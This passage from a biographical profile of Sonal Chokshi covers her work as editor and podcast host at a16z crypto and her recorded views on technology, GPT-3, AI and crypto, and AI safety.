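The traffic figures fit his explanation, but they fit others too. Readers may have left because they were bored, or because the editors were publishing less as staff departed. Crypto prices also fell sharply in 2022, which probably hurt a site that covered crypto so heavily. Without the firm's own numbers, or a former editor willing to talk, there is no way to tell how much each factor mattered.

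Future's articles stayed online for years after it closed, and Andreessen Horowitz continued to pursue direct media. In 2026 the firm had a "New Media" team that made launch videos for founders, including Fei-Fei Li of the AI company World Labs. Li recalled that four weeks before a launch, the team proposed filming the announcement on a stage made of LED screens, with World Labs' product generating the scenery live.

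### Editor in chief of a16z crypto

Chokshi moved to a16z crypto in 2022, the year Future stopped publishing. Neither she nor the firm seems to have publicly given a reason, and nobody has shown that the two events were connected.

She was already doing a good deal of work on crypto, which is the subject of three of the five pieces on her author page at Future. Two of those three are reading lists that extended the idea of the Crypto Canon, one on NFTs (tokens that record who owns a digital item) and the other on DAOs (organisations whose members make decisions through software on a blockchain).

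In mid-2026 she was still Editor in Chief of Crypto and part of the crypto marketing team, according to the firm's page about her. The recent work listed there includes a news discussion about stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency), guidance on choosing a blockchain to build on, advice on communicating in crypto, and a debate about blockchain architectures with Solana, an Ethereum rival.

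Her new podcast was "web3 with a16z". Backers use the term "web3" for internet services built on blockchains, in which users can own parts of the network. In the show's shorthand, the first web let people read, the second let them write and the third lets them own.

Chokshi hosted an introductory episode, which Andreessen Horowitz also released on its main podcast. Her guests, who all worked for the firm, were Chris Dixon, who founded and leads a16z crypto; Ali Yahya, another general partner; and Tim Roughgarden, a16z crypto's head of research. They discussed how blockchains, crypto and web3 relate, and which lessons from earlier eras of the web still apply.

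She also interviewed outsiders on the new show, including Nadia Asparouhova in a 2025 episode about *Antimemetics*. Asparouhova's book is about antimemes, ideas that people tend to keep to themselves or forget, sometimes because they are taboo. According to Hackett and Chokshi's notes in *web3 with a16z crypto*, Chokshi and Asparouhova discussed how ideas take off in group chats, how they change or stay contained there, and what it takes to move an idea from commentary to action. They also discussed criticisms of the book.

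Chokshi had interviewed Asparouhova before, about an earlier book on open-source software and about how open-source culture was changing. This episode had less to do with crypto than most, although according to the notes there is a connection. With it, Chokshi kept up her habit of building episodes around authors, even on a show about one industry.

Another of her episodes explained prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays a dollar and sells for 60 cents, traders put the chance of the event at roughly 60%. Chokshi paired Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, with Scott Kominers, a Harvard Business School professor and research partner at a16z crypto.

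They covered how to design such a market and its strengths and weaknesses. They then discussed wider uses, including futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by betting on their results, and the problems of scientific publishing. Blockchains were only one part of the discussion. The team first released the episode around the 2024 US election and reran it in 2025, when the subject was back in the news, so it met her old aim of making things that outlast the day's news.

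A later episode on the same subject was much closer to the firm's business. At a summit that a16z crypto held for founders, Robert Hackett interviewed Tarek Mansour, who runs Kalshi, a prediction market in which Andreessen Horowitz is an investor. Mansour explained why he doesn't consider prediction markets gambling. The episode notes don't mention the firm's investment in Kalshi, but they link to a disclosures page that leads to a list of its investments. That is more disclosure than Wiener found beside the essays on Future.

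Hackett was the show's regular host by then. Episode notes from November 2025 name him as host, though the podcast's general description still identifies the host as "the longtime showrunner" of the a16z Podcast, meaning Chokshi. Of the eleven most recent episodes at that point, she had hosted two, including the repeat on prediction markets, and had joined her editorial colleagues on a third for their annual conversation about what they were reading. Three of the others came from other podcasts.

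## What has she said about technology and AI?

Most of Chokshi's known opinions about technology come from interviews she has given and remarks she made while hosting podcasts. The interviews are better evidence of her views, because a host may ask a question on listeners' behalf or agree with a guest just to keep the conversation moving.

### Technology in daily life

Chokshi thinks that how and why people use technology matters more than how much they use it. She argued this on Software Engineering Daily in 2019, when the host asked her about overwork and she brought up her friends' arguments over children's screen time. She worried about a child whose eyes glazed over in front of a television, but not about one who was engaged and learning. She also pointed out that a teacher addressing thirty pupils is also communicating in one direction.

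The host later asked how much technology would be ideal in a child's education. She wouldn't name an amount, because she doesn't separate technology from the rest of life and counts a pencil as technology. She recalled the numeracy project from her graduate years, in which children aged two and a half or three counted while playing hopscotch and kept track of the parts of their Lego towers. She took this to mean that people are born able to engage with technology.

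The hopscotch example is weak support for such a broad conclusion. The children were learning mathematics through play, but nobody had designed the game to keep them playing for another hour. The number of hours also matters more than she allows, since even an excellent programme takes time from sleep and friends. Her rule is most useful to parents who count the hours but ignore what the child is doing.

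She said that reading had probably isolated her more than her phone had. But two years earlier, in *Brains, Bodies, Minds … and Techno-Religions* (Harari, Russell and Chokshi, 2017), she told the historian Yuval Harari that she used to win awards for her handwriting, but that using a phone had reduced it to "chicken scratch".

In the same conversation she called technology the greatest accelerator humans have had, because it let them cross the sea without growing gills. She added that it has no direction of its own. When Harari said that nobody could stop technological progress, she replied, "It's inevitable," and he added that people could still influence where it led. Her later hope that Future would attract optimists, not just cheerleaders, is consistent with this exchange. She expects technology to advance and would like it to go well, but she has said little about who should direct it.

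She is most enthusiastic about technology that lets more people take part. In 2019 she said that early blogging, which she had loved, felt like insiders writing for each other, while anyone with a phone could listen to a podcast. She also praised Descript, which lets people edit a recording as if it were a text document, and disclosed that the firm had invested in it.

### Research laboratories and open source

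Chokshi's view of research comes from her years at PARC. She told Software Engineering Daily that start-ups are best at moving fast on uncertain technologies, partly because they are closer to the eventual users. She said government money is best for ideas that nobody will have a financial reason to pursue for twenty or thirty years. In her view, universities and industrial laboratories do best when a problem needs several disciplines, because few other institutions are organised to bring them together.

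Even while she worked at PARC, she felt that it was competing on some projects that a start-up would finish sooner. Cloud computing and better programming tools had since made it easier for small companies to build things.

The division is sensible, though AI fits it poorly. Google, a large company, introduced the type of network behind GPT-3, the language model Chokshi covered in 2020. OpenAI, which started as a research institution, then spent millions of dollars training GPT-3 and sold access to it. Chokshi returned to research funding in 2024, in a16z's *Where Innovation Happens*, an interview with Matt Clifford. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds ambitious research. They discussed new ways for a country to pay for breakthroughs.

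She also thinks much of the best work happens outside any one institution, and likes the computer scientist Bill Joy's remark that the smartest people will never all work for you. Open-source software, which anyone may use and change, lets an organisation benefit from the work of people it doesn't employ. But somebody has to maintain the software, often without pay, and Chokshi thinks crypto can solve this problem. In 2019 she described crypto as at once a community, a technology, a network, a currency and a set of incentives. The currency matters because it can "bring capitalism to open source", a phrase she credited to her colleague Chris Dixon.

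She didn't explain how the payments would work, but Ali Yahya, a general partner, gave an example when she hosted him on a16z crypto's *AI x crypto*. A network could issue tokens to the people who build and supply it. A small fee from each payment on the network would go into a treasury that the token holders owned together, so contributors would share in the network's success.

The problem is real, but tokens are an unreliable way to pay maintainers. Their price depends on traders as well as the software, so a maintainer's income could collapse in a bad year for crypto even if more people were using the code. Investors can also buy tokens without maintaining anything, and Andreessen Horowitz is one of those investors. Chokshi did say she was not giving investment advice.

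Her interest in how people get paid extends beyond crypto. When Morris asked in 2021 what advice she had for his daughter, who edited a school newspaper, Chokshi suggested learning how creative work makes money, and mentioned subscriptions and revenue sharing as well as crypto.

### Early conversations about AI

Chokshi often approached AI through child development. In *When Humanity Meets A.I.* (Chokshi, Chen and Li, 2016), she and her colleague Frank Chen interviewed Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and had just become the firm's visiting professor. Chokshi complained that people talked too much about supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples humans have labelled, and too little about how computers' learning differed from children's. Li agreed, but said researchers didn't know much about how children learn either.

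When they turned to creativity, Li pointed to AlphaGo, which had just beaten a champion at Go with moves that astonished experts. Chokshi called this logical creativity and said she was more interested in the kind that defies logic, such as Jackson Pollock's. She thought no computer would splatter paint, because it was "the most inefficient, irrational thing to possibly do". A minute later she wondered whether a system trained on the history of art might pass through its phases and arrive at Pollock's style by itself. Image generators have since produced splatter paintings on request, but they had Pollock's work to learn from, so her question remains open.

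Her guest and her colleague raised most of the risks. Chen brought up the criticism that Tesla had released its autopilot too early, and Li said she wouldn't put her children in the car. Chen also described the trolley problem, in which a self-driving car has to choose whom to hit. Chokshi said people find it frustratingly abstract, but she defended it as a way to work out who is accountable and which trade-offs we accept.

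Li had noticed that people worried about AI turning evil and about how few women and minorities worked on it, but usually discussed the two separately. She thought both came from a lack of humanistic thinking in the field, and that more students would join if they saw how AI could help with problems such as ageing. Chokshi agreed that the field should welcome such people, but warned against the cliché that only women and minorities care about "the soft problems".

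In the 2017 conversation, Harari predicted that AI might make many people unemployable. Chokshi asked where they would find meaning, a question she thought people forgot when debating a universal basic income. She also mentioned the danger of entrenching inequality. Harari then warned that enhancement could turn an economic gap into a biological one. Chokshi replied only "Yes" at the time, so the evidence that this point mattered to her is her 2019 statement that it had changed her mind.

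She pushed back more on schools. Harari imagined an AI tutor that would follow a child everywhere and adapt to the child's strengths and weaknesses. Chokshi said educators had long seen this kind of personalisation as a holy grail, but that children also go to school to learn to live with each other. Harari answered that they could learn this elsewhere, with friends of different ages.

### How she sorted the hype about GPT-3

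The best example of how she frames AI is *16 Minutes on the News #37* (Chen and Chokshi, 2020), from 29 July 2020. OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3 in May and had recently given some developers access. Chokshi listed what people had made with it, including screenplays, business advice and website designs, and warned that these were cherry-picked. Her favourite was a set of founding principles for a religion.

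Before they judged the hype, Chokshi asked Chen to explain what GPT-3 was. He described a neural network that had learned to predict text and had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. She then pointed out that people who said they were using GPT-3 were really using OpenAI's API, a commercial service that let developers' programs send requests to GPT-3 and also included other technology.

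Next she asked how the paper could call language models "few-shot learners", meaning that they could learn from a few examples, when GPT-3 had been trained on about half a trillion words. Chen explained that training and learning from examples were separate steps. OpenAI first trained the model on all that text, adjusting its parameters along the way. Afterwards, a user could include one or two worked examples in a request, such as a completed analogy, and the model would follow the pattern without any change to its parameters.

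A good editor asks this sort of question, because a newcomer who took "few-shot" literally would have badly misjudged how much data the system needed.

Chokshi said GPT-3 did some complicated things well and some easy things badly, and quoted the researchers' warning that it could contradict itself and lose coherence in long passages. She laughed because the same was true of human writing she had edited. Chen was impressed that the model could add two-digit numbers after training only on text, but said it did badly with four-digit numbers. When she asked about building companies on GPT-3, he said it was too early to tell.

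Chokshi brought up jobs, quoting a forecast by Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor, that within ten to twenty years many jobs would follow the pattern "human describes; AI builds; human debugs". Chen answered that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that AI would automate some and create others. Chokshi saw an opening for people without elite degrees, since someone who was good at describing things might do better than someone with years of technical training. Buterin was too cautious about the timing, as many programmers were already working this way five years later.

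She also asked about racist and stereotyped output. Chen said this was bound to happen with a system that had learned from the whole internet. Chokshi suggested it might be easier to fix a technical system than to change people and society, though she added, "I don't mean to be solutionistic". Chen proposed a filter that anyone could inspect and adjust. Chokshi was right that a company can change its software faster than a society can change its habits, but someone still has to decide what the filter should block, and people disagree about that.

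Near the end she asked how anyone could tell whether such a system was getting smarter. Chen said that tests could compare its performance with that of other systems but couldn't show how much it understood. Chokshi wondered whether that mattered in practice, and asked whether a child who can work out the change in a shop also needs to understand what arithmetic means.

Chen had mentioned fake news as one reason OpenAI limited access. Neither of them discussed whether people might lose control of an AI system, although Chen said several times that GPT-3 might be a step towards general intelligence. The firm re-released the episode in May 2024 as *ARCHIVE* (Chen, Chokshi and Harris, 2024).

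### AI and crypto

After Chokshi moved to a16z crypto, her AI episodes were largely about what blockchains could do for AI. *AI x crypto* probably dates from 2023, since the speakers treated GPT-4 as the latest model. Her guests were Yahya and Dan Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer who advises the firm. Yahya argued that AI concentrates power in large companies and that crypto is a natural counterweight. Chokshi asked Boneh whether this was inherent in the two technologies or "an artifact of the way things are done right now". He didn't really settle the question, but said that their techniques were quite different and that each could help the other.

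Chokshi got clearer answers to her more practical questions. The guests were excited about zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A bank could use one to show that it had assessed every loan applicant with the same secret model. When Chokshi asked what the technology could already do, Boneh said it worked for some medium-sized models but not for anything as large as GPT-3, and that proving how a model had been trained was not yet feasible.

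She also found a practical flaw in a plan to fight deepfakes with cameras that sign their pictures. She said almost nobody publishes a photograph exactly as the camera took it, and Boneh confirmed that any edit would stop readers from checking the signature. He suggested using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the editor had made only permitted changes, such as shrinking the picture.

Chokshi liked Yahya's idea of a social network on which users could pick the algorithm that chose their posts, and said she would rather follow people with similar interests than her friends' recommendations. She claimed that this was possible only with crypto and AI. That was too strong, because the social network Bluesky introduced a choice of feeds in 2023 without a blockchain.

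Boneh wondered whom buyers of digital art would be supporting if machines made it. Chokshi said that the person who writes the prompt is an artist too, and she saw the question as an old argument about new tools. In 2016 she had asked whether a computer could be an artist, but now she credited the person using it.

Yahya also said we should judge self-driving cars by whether they crash less often than human drivers, since nobody can promise they will never crash. He wanted to judge AI-written code the same way. "That's exactly right," Chokshi said. This is one of the few times she has endorsed a standard for how safe an AI system should be, though she was agreeing with a guest in passing.

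By 2025 she was arguing for one application herself. She wrote in her introduction to the episode *AI vs. ID* (Lazzarin, Ludwig and colleagues) that bots, AI agents and deepfakes were changing the internet drastically, "and so we will need proof of who's human". The episode was about World, a project that scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to verify that they are human. Two of her guests worked on the project, and the third was Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer. Yahya had said in the earlier episode that the firm was an investor in World.

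The need for such proof is plausible, and the episode covered privacy and common misconceptions. But all three guests had a reason to want the project to succeed, and at Wired, Chokshi would have made them explain the problem without mentioning the product.

### AI safety and regulation

Chokshi does not seem to have said publicly what she thinks of AI safety as a field or of AI regulation. She interviewed Clifford after he helped organise the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but a16z's notes mention the summit as part of his background.

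Her colleagues have been more outspoken, though their views are not evidence of hers. The episodes listed with a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2026) include Lazzarin's case against pausing AI and Steven Sinofsky's complaint that the language of AI safety is ruining the debate. Marc Andreessen published his best-known essays in favour of AI in 2023, after Chokshi had moved to the crypto team.
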